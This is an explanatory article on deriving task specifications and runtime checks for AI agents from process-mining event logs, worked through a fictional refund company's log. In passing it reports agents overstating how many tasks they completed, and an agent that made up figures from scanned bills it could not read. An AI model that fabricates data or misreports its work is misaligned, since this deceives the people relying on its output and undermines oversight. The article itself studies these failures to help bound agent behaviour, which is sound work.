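# Deriving task specifications for AI agents from observed human workflows

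## What a task specification is and what an event log records

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing and calling software tools, for example to look up an order, write to a customer or make a payment. Companies now give these agents office work that employees used to do. The employees' work has usually left records, because ordering, accounting and customer systems store what happened and when. The field of process mining uses these records to reconstruct how people actually work. One of its methods, conformance checking, compares recorded work with a model of the process and finds where the two differ.

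Together they suggest a way to tell an agent what it may do. An organisation would derive the task's limits from its records, have someone responsible correct those limits, and test the agent's actions against the corrected version. How well this works depends on how much of a task specification the records can supply.

### From a mandate to a specification

Suppose a company tells an agent to "handle refunds sensibly". An experienced clerk could follow that instruction because they already know which refunds need a manager's signature and what to do when an order number does not exist. The agent has only the instruction, its tools and whatever documents it can find. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, uses the term latent constraint for a requirement that exists before the work starts but does not appear in the instruction.

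*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in instructions by whether they leave open the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, since "top" could refer to revenue or to the number of orders. The researchers then removed pieces of information from tasks that agents could already do. On one set of tasks, all of which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model had solved within three tries, its success rate fell to 60.5% with one piece missing and to 38.7% with two. With two pieces missing but a simulated user answering its questions, the model succeeded 80.6% of the time. Vague wording could be worse than leaving the information out. Agents often made a confident wrong guess when they read "the file" or "an appropriate color", which are vague in the same way as "sensibly", whereas an outright gap may be easier to notice.

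Missing constraints are also the hardest gap to spot from outside, because agents can still complete the task without them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses (the software around a model that manages its context and tool calls) on 48 tasks, each in a full version and in six versions with something vague or missing. A run succeeded only if it passed separate checks for completion and compliance. With full instructions, 77.0% of runs completed the task and 76.5% succeeded. Without the goal, completion dropped to 13.8%. Without the constraints, such as permitted actions and approval rules, completion was 77.5%, but compliance was 4.7% and no runs succeeded. That is partly a result of the design, which held agents to rules they hadn't been told. But an agent would be in the same position at a company whose refund rules are known to its clerks but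 not written down. The company couldn't rely on the agent to ask, either. The researchers estimate that fully answering every question the agents asked would have raised success to only 3.2%.

The target of the action also matters. In tests with instructions for running software infrastructure, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents acted on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope mainly because the target was unclear. They coped better with weakly worded intentions, as long as only one target was possible.

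A task specification defines an agent's goal, its permitted actions, the order and data conditions on those actions, the approvals it needs and the end state it must reach, written so that someone can check a run against it. It should also cover when the agent has to stop or ask. The table gives these parts for the refund agent. The company, its rules and its records are fictional.

| Part | What it settles | Refund agent |
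|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome the organisation wants | A customer who is entitled to a refund gets the right amount, once |
| Permitted actions | Which tools the agent may use | Look up orders, request approval, pay, decline, notify |
| Order | Which steps must precede others | Check the order before paying |
| Data conditions | Facts on which a step depends | The order belongs to this customer; the refund does not exceed the price |
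| Approvals | Who must agree, and to what | A manager approves any refund above 100 euros before payment |
| End state | What must be true when the run is over | One payment or one refusal on record, and a notified customer |
| Stop or ask | When the agent should not go on alone | The order is missing, or the manager does not reply |

The approval entry is the company's written rule. A manager would have to decide the other entries, or an analyst would have to find them out.

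To make "check a run" precise, researchers treat a run as a sequence of steps. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, define a specification as something that picks out the admissible sequences from all possible ones. In *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning and enforcing safe agent behaviour, the specification is a logical formula over the agent's tool calls, each with its arguments and its result. The paper's example concerns cancelled reservations, and it carries over to refunds:

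*For every Pay(x) there is an earlier Check(x′) such that x = x′.*

The last condition is easy to forget, but without it an agent could check one customer's order and then make a payment on another's. Each tool also has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. A separate test checks the final state, for example whether the correct refund went out. This test is necessary because an agent that does nothing breaks no rule about payments. The rules are necessary too, because an agent can pay the correct refund without the approval it needed.

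Data conditions take the most patience to write. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) includes a worked specification for cancelling a retail order. It requires that the user owns the order, the order's status is "pending", the reason is one of two accepted ones, and a projection of the refund is available. It also treats the refund as a consequence that needs confirmation. A developer wrote all this by hand from the tool descriptions, the business policy and the way the system changes state. Process mining might shorten that work, at least where past cases show which facts people looked at.

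The rules for stopping and asking should keep an agent from acting when it should hold back, without making it stop needlessly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes eight situations in which an agent should hold back. Some, such as a missing parameter, are visible before the agent calls any tool, and others emerge only during the run. It also treats needless refusal as a failure. A rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how easily a specification can make an agent ask too often. It sends an action to a person if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. If a payment counts as irreversible, a refund agent under this rule would ask about every refund, even one of five euros, and the 100-euro threshold would have no effect.

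An agent may fail to follow even a complete specification. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, extracted 509 directions from the instructions for 87 tasks and found that seven models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of them. The share of tasks the agents claimed to have completed was also 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share that passed the official tests. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore use a separate program to judge whether requirements are met. The program enforces a requirement only if it is mandatory and a reliable test for it exists. The agent treats ambiguous or subjective requirements as advice. The program could enforce the 100-euro rule if it had a trustworthy record of approvals, but "sensibly" could only be advice because it is subjective.

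### What an event log contains

An event log is a record of work in which each event has at least a case, an activity and a time. A case is one instance of the work, such as a refund request, and an activity is a step in it. The log for a refund of 140 euros might contain five events with the same case number: received at 9:02, order checked at 9:40, approved at 11:15, paid at 11:20 and customer notified at 11:21. Events can also have other attributes, such as the employee's name or the amount.

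The activities of one case, in time order, form its trace. A variant is a distinct sequence of activities, shared by all cases that follow it. For many purposes, a log can be reduced to a list of traces with a count for each, which van der Aalst and Carmona (2022), in *Process Mining Handbook*, call a simplified event log. It omits employees, amounts and clock times. Anyone looking for the refund rules needs the amounts, because the approval rule depends on them.

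The refund company's log has 100 cases. Its activities are R (receive the request), C (check the order), A (get manager approval), P (pay), D (decline) and N (notify the customer).

| Variant | Cases | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| R, C, P, N | 60 | The clerk checked the order and paid |
| R, C, A, P, N | 20 | A manager approved before payment |
| R, C, D, N | 10 | The clerk declined the request after the check |
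| R, C, P, A, N | 6 | A manager approved after payment |
| R, P, N | 3 | The clerk paid without a recorded check |
| R, C, A, P, P, N | 1 | A manager approved, and the company paid twice |

Ninety of the cases contain a payment. The 27 refunds above 100 euros also contain a manager's approval, while the 63 refunds of 100 euros or less do not. The company's policy document requires approval before payment for every refund above 100 euros, but this rule is not in the log. Of the 27 large refunds, 21 followed the required order and six did not. A reader with only the log could not tell which group was right.

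In the example log, the two most common variants cover 80 cases, and the last ten cases contain everything that might worry an auditor. Real logs are often lopsided in the same way. According to van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, a fifth of the variants typically describe 80% of the cases, while the remaining cases often contain most of the compliance and performance problems.

The log is also a poor guide to the goal. Process models usually have no explicit goals, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out, and represent a goal as a set of designated final states. All six variants of the refund log end in N, so the end state inferred from the log would be "customer notified". The case with two payments reaches that state just as the other cases do.

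Event logs can record an agent's runs in the same format as human work. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) extends XES, the standard file format for event logs, with attributes for agents, so that ordinary process mining tools can read records of an agent's actions. A trace can then represent one agent run instead of one clerk's case, and an analyst can compare both with the same process model.

### Process models and process mining

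A process model is a formal description of which activity sequences are possible or allowed. A descriptive model shows what people did, while a normative model shows what is required or permitted. Van der Aalst and Carmona note that models computed from logs are descriptive, while models that people draw by hand are often normative. A deviation is any mismatch between a trace and a model. It indicates undesired behaviour if the model is normative, but only an unusual case if the model describes the usual cases.

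If an analyst builds a descriptive model from the three most common refund variants, the six late approvals count as deviations only because they are rare. The sequence R, C, P, N fits the model even for a refund of 5,000 euros, because the model contains no amounts.

Normative models can also leave more freedom than a list of steps. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) distinguish an operational frame, which sets out how to do the work, from a normative frame, which sets out obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Their example is an agent that must reject late student assignments. An operational frame would tell it to look up the student, record the details in a database and send an email. A normative frame could replace all three steps with a single prohibition on deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent may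 then choose the order itself. Similarly, a specification for refunds could prescribe R, C, A, P, N step by step or forbid paying a large refund before approval.

Process mining began in the late 1990s as an attempt to compute a Petri net, a type of diagram with states and transitions, from example traces. The Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst coined the name. ProM, an open-source toolkit, appeared in 2004 with 29 plug-ins, and the first commercial tools followed a few years later. In 2009 the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, set up a task force, which defined the first version of the event log format XES in 2010. XES became an IEEE standard in 2016. By 2022 there were more than 40 commercial tools.

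The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining divides the field into three tasks:

- Discovery computes a process model from an event log, without any other prior information.
- Conformance checking compares an existing model with a log of the same process. A common method is to compute alignments, which match each trace step by step to the closest run that the model allows.
- Enhancement uses the log to extend or improve an existing model, for example by adding waiting times.

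Later work has added prediction and automatic responses. In one example from van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, a system notifies the manager when an employee repeatedly skips a check.

### The route from log to runtime check

To bound an agent's task this way, an organisation first computes a descriptive model from an event log. People who know the rules then review the model, remove what should not have happened and add what the log lacks. The revised model is the task specification. A program then applies it as a runtime check, testing each proposed action before the agent carries it out. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) already covers much of this process. It derives models and rules for eight roles from the records of a GitHub software project and generates agents from them.

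The review is still necessary. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) describe agents that use process mining to learn the state of the process and how it might improve, but managers set the constraints on what the agents do. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that a discovered model can describe the past but does not by itself justify an action. Calvanese and colleagues suggest inferring normative rules from the traces of well-behaved agents, but somebody must first decide which agents behaved well, and for the refund log that decision requires the written rule.

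Suppose the agent proposes to pay a refund of 140 euros and its trace so far is R, C. The amount is above 100 euros and no A has occurred, so under the rule the program holds the payment and the agent has to ask a manager. Yang and colleagues want systems to treat this outcome as no less valid than acting, deferring or refusing. The program would have held six of the 27 large refunds in the log at this point for a signature.

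## Turning records of human work into a usable event log

The refund company's log is tidy because the company is fictional. A real company would have to assemble its log from systems built to take orders and move money, and its choices in assembling the log would affect which rules anyone could later find in it.

### Where events come from

Most event logs start in the databases of business software such as SAP or Salesforce. These databases are full of timestamps, but the timestamps sit in many different tables, and van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook warns that extracting them can take a long time. Suppose the refund company keeps requests, approvals and payments in separate tables. An analyst would build the log roughly like this:

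1. Choose the process and the period, and find the tables that hold the records.
2. Turn each relevant timestamp into an event. A row in the payments table becomes a payment, and a status that changes from "open" to "declined" becomes a refusal.
3. Assign each event to a case. If the payments table contains only a bank reference, the analyst has to look up the matching refund request in another table.
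4. Group technical records into activities. The system may write a lock, an update and a confirmation for what a clerk would call one payment.
5. Keep the attributes that a rule might need, such as the amount and the employee.
6. Sort the events of each case by time, and look for gaps, duplicates and impossible values.

The last step can catch errors such as a swapped day and month, which the handbook gives as an example of a manual data entry mistake. If someone types a refund's date as 4 March instead of 3 April, the company appears to have paid it a month before the customer asked for it.

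Records from software repositories take less work to convert, because every comment, review and code change on GitHub already has a time, an author and a type. The project that generated agents for eight software roles used GitHub records. It is less obvious what to treat as a case, since an analyst could follow a bug report, a proposed code change or a whole release, and one code change may fix several bugs.

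Business systems mostly record changes. If a clerk opens an order, reads it and closes it, the database may look the same as before, even though the clerk has done the check that the refund rules depend on. A log of clicks and keystrokes would include that visit, and a screen recording would also show what the clerk saw. But these sources don't label events with case numbers or activity names. A keystroke log might contain the letter "h" and a time, and someone has to work out that the keystroke belongs to an email about a particular refund.

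### One order with two invoices

Traditional process mining assumes that every event belongs to exactly one case, but business records often don't fit this pattern. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that orders 500 cows and then raises the order to 600. The company receives one invoice for the first 500 cows and another for the extra 100, and pays each invoice separately.

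| Time (2022) | Event | Objects it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January, 09:15 | Create order | Requisition, order |
| 13 January, 12:00 | Change quantity | Order |
| 14 January, 12:00 | Insert invoice | Order, invoice 1 |
| 16 January, 11:00 | Insert invoice | Order, invoice 2 |
| 30 January, 23:00 | Insert payment | Invoice 1, payment 1 |
| 31 January, 22:00 | Insert payment | Invoice 2, payment 2 |

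To use a traditional tool, an analyst has to flatten these records by picking one type of object as the case. If the invoice is the case, both traces need the order's history, so "create order" and "change quantity" appear twice. Six events become eight, and counting the "create order" events gives two orders instead of one. This duplication is called convergence. It also happens when one payment covers several invoices, and *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) points out that the company then seems to have received more payments than it did.

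With the order as the case, the events form one trace: create order, change quantity, insert invoice, insert invoice, insert payment, insert payment. No event is duplicated, but the trace no longer shows which payment belongs to which invoice, a problem called divergence. The trace ends in two payments, like the refund that the fictional company paid twice, although here both payments are correct. It also places the first payment directly after the second invoice, as if that invoice had led to the payment.

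Even this trace takes some work to build, because the payments have no direct link to the order. If the analyst collects only the events that belong to the order, the trace will omit both payments. *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023), a literature review, calls this problem "deficiency". Its example is a purchase requisition that never leads to an order and so is missing from any log that uses orders as cases.

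False orderings can be worse than the one in the cow example. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (van der Aalst and Berti, 2020) shows records from a shop that picks and ships the items of an order separately. In one order of three items, the shop ships one item 55 minutes before it picks another. If each customer order is treated as one case, "ship item" comes directly before "pick item" in this trace, although the shop picked each item before shipping it. A model computed from such traces could allow an agent to ship an item that nobody has picked. The refund formula avoids the same mistake by requiring the check and the payment to concern the same refund.

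How often this happens depends on the data. *Multi-Dimensional Event Data in Graph Databases* (2020) examined BPIC17, a public log of loan applications and the offers made in response. In the flattened log, 15% of the event pairs that seemed to follow each other directly did not, and more than half of the real pairs were missing.

OCEL 2.0 is a format for object-centric event logs, in which one event may belong to several objects. It stores each event once and lists the objects involved, so an analyst can read the history of each object separately. For invoice 2, the history is its arrival on 16 January and its payment on 31 January, with no events from invoice 1 in between. The format also stores links between objects, and the analyst can follow them from the order to its invoices and then to the payments. Each link can have a label that describes its role.

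OCEL 2.0 also keeps old values when an attribute changes, which the first version could not do. The value of an attribute at time *t* is the latest one recorded at or before *t*. The quantity of the cow order is therefore 500 on 11 January and 600 from noon on 13 January. Analysts need this history for rules that involve amounts. For example, if a clerk raises a refund from 90 to 140 euros, an analyst who sees only the final amount can't tell whether an unapproved payment went out before or after the increase.

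The company has to decide which object each rule applies to. If an order has two invoices, "one payment per invoice" is correct, while "one payment per order" would block the second payment. Similarly, if an agent handles twelve refunds in one run, a check that treats the whole run as a single case would wrongly flag eleven of the payments as extra.

### Missing and misleading events

A log with well-chosen cases can still be inaccurate. In the refund log, six approvals come after the payment. The managers may have approved these refunds late, or they may have agreed by phone in the morning and clicked the approval button in the afternoon. If they agreed by phone, the company followed its rule and the log has the wrong order. The three payments without a recorded check are also ambiguous, since the clerks may have read the orders without leaving a trace in the database. Before an analyst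 turns either pattern into a rule for an agent, it's worth going through a few of these cases with the people who handled them.

Batch timestamps can produce the same pattern throughout a log. Suppose managers approve refunds in a separate program, which transfers its records to the main system every day at 18:00. If the log uses the transfer time, all 27 approvals will seem to come after payments made during the day. Some systems store only a date. An approval and a payment on the same day have the same timestamp, and their order in the log may depend on how the software sorts them. An analyst should treat such events as unordered, or look for a more precise time elsewhere.

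Shared accounts hide who did something. In a second example from Berti and colleagues' specification, an employee called Mario enters an invoice before there is an order for it. Sam, a financial controller, blocks the payment. Sixteen hours later Mario removes the block, and the payment goes out at the end of the month. The problem is visible because Mario and Sam have their own accounts. If both had used a login called "finance", the log would show the same user blocking the payment and then removing the block, which could be an ordinary correction. All the payments in the specification's examples come from a user called "Robot", so the payment events alone don't show which person was responsible. For a rule that requires a manager's approval, the log has to identify the manager, or at least show that the account belonged to one.

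Work on the phone or on paper leaves no event unless somebody writes it down. Language models can help turn these written accounts into event logs. Seeth, Tavares and Schuster (2026), in *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs*, trained three small open models to do this. Because they found no suitable collection of texts with matching logs, they had larger models write police reports from existing logs of traffic fines, and hospital discharge summaries from existing logs of sepsis treatments. After training on the police reports, the small models did much better than with prompts alone.

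Extracting events from these texts was easier than it would be from many real notes. The larger models wrote them from the complete trace, and two people who checked 60 of the police reports found that nearly all contained every activity in the right order. A clerk might write only "spoke to customer, all fine", and a model can extract a phone call from that but not an approval the clerk forgot to mention.

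### From clicks to steps

Click and keystroke logs fill some of these gaps, but turning them into activities takes much more work. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* and used their method to compare people with agents. They chose 16 tasks that involve data analysis, engineering, computation, writing or design, such as matching invoices or creating a landing page. They estimate that 71.9% of the daily tasks in 287 US occupations that use computers involve these skills.

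Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task and could use any software they liked, including AI tools. This produced 48 human trajectories, which are recordings of a worker's actions and screens. Another 64 trajectories came from four agents that each attempted all the tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 as its model. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the failures in the study are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

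The recording tool saved every mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot. It treated each typed letter as an action, so the average human trajectory had 5,831 actions. Wang and colleagues reduced this average to 981 by merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, and by turning two clicks within a tenth of a second into a double click. The average agent trajectory had only 34 actions, partly because an agent can enter a whole file in one action. The recordings of ChatGPT Agent and Manus are less exact than the others because the researchers had no access to these agents' real actions and inferred them from the text and screenshots in the user interface.

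Next, a program divided each trajectory into segments by comparing consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and setting a boundary wherever the image changed a lot, such as when a worker switched from a browser to a code editor. This produced too many boundaries, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then merged neighbouring segments that belonged together into steps. For example, it merged "adjust column width", "bold header row" and "add borders" into a single step of formatting a sheet. The model also described the goal of each step and combined small steps into larger ones until it reached the whole task.

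This method may not produce the step boundaries a company needs. Wang and colleagues say the merging is based on shared tools and goals, but the only criterion in their appendix prompt is whether two screens focus on the same software. If a refund clerk checks the order and makes the payment in the same accounting program, the two activities could end up in one step. A rule that requires the check before the payment would then have to come from a finer level of the recording.

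To test the quality of the steps, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each step's actions fitted its goal and whether the step was distinct from its neighbours.

| Share of steps that passed | Human workflows | Agent workflows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions fit the goal | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Distinct from neighbouring steps | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The model that judged the steps had also produced them, and its instructions were lenient, passing any action that attempted to make progress towards the goal. However, its judgments agreed fairly well with those of humans. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.637 for the first test and 0.781 for the second. The human steps, which a company would want to use as its reference, did worse on distinctness.

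Wang and colleagues then used the model to match the steps of different workers, and corrected the matches by hand. According to the main text, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps were in the same order. The appendix gives a lower figure of about 74.5% for all pairs of people and agents. The match was around 84% only between agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI, which is close to the 83.5% match between two people. Agents and people matched at 90.0% in engineering but 72.1% in design, which was not significantly above the 50% that the researchers expected by chance.

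About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. When people used AI for a single step, the match between their workflows and those of unaided workers was still 76.8%, but it fell to 40.3% when they left the whole task to AI. A company that records its staff today may therefore be recording partly automated work, with long stretches in which people review and correct AI output.

### When agents write programs

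People and agents were similar mostly in broad steps such as cleaning data or making slides, and very different in the details. People used Excel, PowerPoint and the design program Figma, while agents wrote code, even for logos and slides. Agents used code in 93.8% of tasks according to the study's main text, but in 100% according to the appendix, because the apparent exceptions were runs in which the agent got stuck looking for files and never reached the main part of the task. One level below the broad steps, the match rate between agents and people was 34.9% for people who also wrote code and only 7.1% for people who didn't.

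This makes clicks a bad standard for checking agents. A model of how clerks move through menus would count almost everything an agent does as a deviation, including correct work.

Broad steps, by contrast, can match even when the work is wrong. In one task, an agent couldn't read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. The description of that step still referred to a script that extracts data from receipts, much as the user's instructions did. A conformance check of step names alone would have found no deviation. Overall, people had an average success rate of 84.6% and agents 47.3%, although agents needed 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed.

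For a refund agent, it makes more sense to compare events that change something in the business, such as an approval, a payment, or a message to the customer. The payment system can record a payment with its refund number whether a clerk clicked a button or a program sent the request. "Run script" is too coarse an event because one script might pay 60 refunds, and the log needs a separate payment event for each.

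Checks that only involve reading are harder to compare, because a clerk opens one order at a time, while an agent may retrieve a thousand with a single database query and use two of them. Somebody has to decide whether such a query counts as checking a particular order, or whether the agent must also record the result of the check. Nobody can settle this from the human log, because it contains no such queries.

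Recordings of people can still help agents in other ways. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent a human workflow for the scanned-bill task, it went through the bills one at a time and completed the task correctly. A human workflow did not help an agent that was stuck on finding files.

### Recording employees at scale

Wang and colleagues recorded 48 freelancers they had hired for the purpose. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record its own employees in the United States. Software on their work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a set list of apps and websites (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta wanted the data to train AI models in basic computer skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. It said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would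 not use the data for anything else.

The dispute was largely about consent. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, an employee asked how to opt out, and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that this was impossible on a company laptop. The software could also record Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that worried employees avoid checking personal email at work. He said the project had passed a privacy review. Meta excluded its European staff, whom privacy and labour laws protect from this kind of tracking. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

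Meta employees worried that the company's keystroke-tracking software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were helping to train their replacements. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme. In response, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

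Later that month, the data turned out to be accessible across the company. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes a security notice about employee data in 45,000 database tables. The exposed material included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. The company paused the programme on 22 June (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). It was still suspended in September, when the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme came back, but had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

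Meta needed to record individual clicks because it wanted to teach models how to operate a computer. A company that wants to set limits for a refund agent needs only the case, the activity, the time, the amount and the approver's role, and most of that is already in its business systems. Screen recordings would be useful mainly for steps those systems miss, such as checking the order, and a few sessions with consenting clerks might be enough.

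Letting people pause the recording is fairer to them, but it leaves gaps in the log. Employees are most likely to pause when they handle sensitive information, so those cases will have more gaps than routine ones. An analyst who finds no check recorded in such a case can't conclude that the clerk skipped it.

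## Computing models and rules from the log

Once the refund company has a usable log, software can use it to compute limits on what the agent may do. The limits can be a process model, which permits only the paths it contains, or a set of rules, which permits anything that doesn't break them. They can also be data conditions, which make a step depend on facts of the case, such as the amount. The refund log is small enough to try all of these by hand.

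### Counting what follows what

Most commercial process mining tools start with a directly-follows graph. The graph has an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever came straight after the first in the same case, and the number on the arrow is how often that happened. These are the counts for the refund log:

| R→C | P→N | C→P | C→A | A→P | C→D | D→N | P→A | A→N | R→P | P→P |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
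| 97 | 84 | 66 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If the agent may follow any arrow, it can pay without checking the order (R→P) and pay repeatedly (P→P). Analysts usually remove rare arrows with a slider, and a cut-off of five deletes exactly these two. But P→A has a count of six and stays, so the agent may still get approval after paying. Because A→P also stays, the agent may follow the path R, C, P, A, P, N and pay both before and after an approval, which no clerk ever did. The graph also allows R, C, A, N, in which a manager approves a refund that nobody pays.

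These paths exist because the graph tracks only the last activity, so the options after A are the same whether or not a payment has already happened. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook describes this as a general weakness, because the graph contains a loop whenever two activities occur in both orders.

A cut-off between seven and ten would work better because it removes P→A and keeps the ten refusals. A cut-off of eleven also removes the refusals, so the agent can no longer decline anything. But an analyst can identify the right range only if they already know that late approvals are wrong and refusals are fine. If there had been twelve late approvals instead of six, no cut-off could have removed them and kept the refusals.

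Analysts can also drop rare activities or rare variants from the log before they draw the graph. Dropping every activity with fewer than 30 events would remove A, which occurs 27 times. The timely and late approvals would then both become R, C, P, N, and the model would no longer contain approvals. The order of the filters also matters. In one of the handbook's examples, filtering activities first and variants second leaves 16 traces with two activities each, while the reverse order leaves ten empty traces.

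### The inductive miner

The inductive miner is a discovery algorithm that avoids the false loop by looking for larger structures in the graph. It divides the activities into groups, divides the log in the same way, and repeats this on each part until every part contains a single activity. Each division is a cut, and the algorithm tries four kinds in this order:

| Cut | Pattern in the graph | Meaning |
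|---|---|---|
| Exclusive choice | No arrows between the groups | Each case uses one group |
| Sequence | Paths lead from earlier groups to later ones and never back | The groups follow each other |
| Parallel | Arrows run both ways between all activities of different groups, and each group can come first or last | The groups can happen in any order |
| Redo loop | Cases start and end in a main group, and the other groups lead from its end back to its start | The main part can repeat, with another step in between |

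A redo loop would appear if clerks checked an order, asked for a receipt and then checked the order again. The refund log has no such step, and the algorithm handles it as follows:

1. Nothing leads back to R or C, and nothing follows N. A sequence cut gives R, then C, then the group of A, P and D, then N.
2. No arrow connects D with A or P, so an exclusive-choice cut separates refusals from payments.
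3. A and P follow each other in both directions, so a parallel cut separates them.
4. C is missing from three cases and A from 63 of the paid ones, so both become optional. One case has two payments, so P becomes repeatable.

The resulting model starts with a request and an optional check, continues with either a refusal or at least one payment, with an optional approval at any point, and ends with the notification. It can reproduce all 100 cases, which the basic inductive miner guarantees for every log. This is a problem here because the model also allows every mistake in the log. An agent that used this model as its boundary could skip the check, pay five times and ask for approval afterwards.

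Filtering out variants with fewer than five cases produces a considerably better model, in which the check is compulsory and payment happens exactly once, although approval can still come before or after payment. The directly-follows graph with the same cut-off allowed a second payment because it could represent the two orders only as a loop. If the analyst raises the cut-off to seven cases, the filter also removes the late approvals, and the algorithm finds a sequence cut between A and P.

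| Model | Cases it reproduces | What it allows |
|---|---:|---|
| Directly-follows graph, arrows below five removed | 96 | Late approval, repeated payment, approval without payment |
| Inductive miner, all cases | 100 | Late approval, repeated payment, payment without a check |
| Inductive miner, variants with at least five cases | 96 | Late approval |
| Inductive miner, variants with at least seven cases | 90 | None of these |

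Of the models in this table, the one that reproduces the fewest cases is the best boundary for the agent. But because it doesn't include refund amounts, it still allows the agent to pay a large refund without approval.

Two other limits of the inductive miner matter for agents. If no cut fits, the algorithm can fall back on a "flower model", which allows the activities in any order and any number of times. Used as a boundary, this model only limits which tools an agent can use. The algorithm's models, called process trees, are also bad at connecting choices that are far apart in a process. Suppose clerks record at the start whether a customer paid by card or voucher, and at the end refund the customer by the same method. The miner would treat these as two independent choices, so the agent could refund a voucher payment to a card.

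### Rules instead of paths

Declare is a language for process rules. An analyst fills in templates such as "x before y" with activities, and any sequence that breaks no rule is permitted. A refund agent could therefore look up a customer's earlier orders even if no clerk had ever done so, though the lookup would count as a deviation under a model of paths.

Each template corresponds to a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a logic for statements about sequences that end. In the formulas below, □ means "at every step", ◇ "now or later", ◆ "now or earlier", ○ "at the next step, which must exist", and ¬ "not".

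| Declare rule | Formula | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence(C, P) | □(P → ◆C) | No payment without an earlier check |
| Response(P, N) | □(P → ◇N) | Every payment leads to a later notification |
| AtMostOne(P) | □(P → ¬○◇P) | No second payment after a payment |

The logic needs finite traces because an agent's run has to end. The agent breaks the response rule if its run ends without the notification (N), whereas on an endless sequence it could put off the notification forever without breaking the rule at any identifiable step.

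Small differences between templates can determine whether a rule detects a duplicate payment. Precedence(A, P) requires an approval before any payment, but one approval is enough for any number of payments. The case in which the company paid a refund twice (R, C, A, P, P, N) therefore satisfies it. AlternatePrecedence(A, P) is stricter and requires a new approval for each payment, so the same case violates it.

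Plain Declare can't express the company's approval rule, which applies only to large refunds. An extension called MP-Declare adds conditions on an event's attributes:

*□((P ∧ amount > 100) → ◆A)*

*Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives a similar example, in which only a manager may decide on an application. It takes its rules from reference models of good practice and uses the log only to find violations, so a rule doesn't have to be common in the log to count.

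### What a threshold keeps

To mine rules from a log, software fills in the templates with every combination of activities and counts how often each rule holds. The number of candidate rules grows quickly. *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) gives 3,424 possible rules for a hospital's log of sepsis cases. Analysts therefore look only at rules that hold more often than a set threshold.

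The count has to leave out cases to which a rule doesn't apply. The event that triggers a rule is called its activation. For "check before payment", the activation is a payment. The ten refused cases in the refund log contain no payment, so they satisfy the rule vacuously. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) distinguishes vacuous satisfaction from satisfaction and violation. Without this distinction, a rule that fails whenever it applies can still score well. For example, "approval before every refusal" fails in all ten cases with a refusal but holds vacuously in the other 90, so software that counted those 90 as successes would give it a score of 0.9.

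Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, use these two measures:

*support = cases that activate and satisfy the rule ÷ all cases*

*confidence = cases that activate and satisfy the rule ÷ cases that activate it*

| Rule | Activated | Satisfied | Support | Confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C before P | 90 | 87 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
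| A before P | 90 | 21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| A before P, if above 100 euros | 27 | 21 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| A before or after P, if above 100 euros | 27 | 27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| N is the last activity | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

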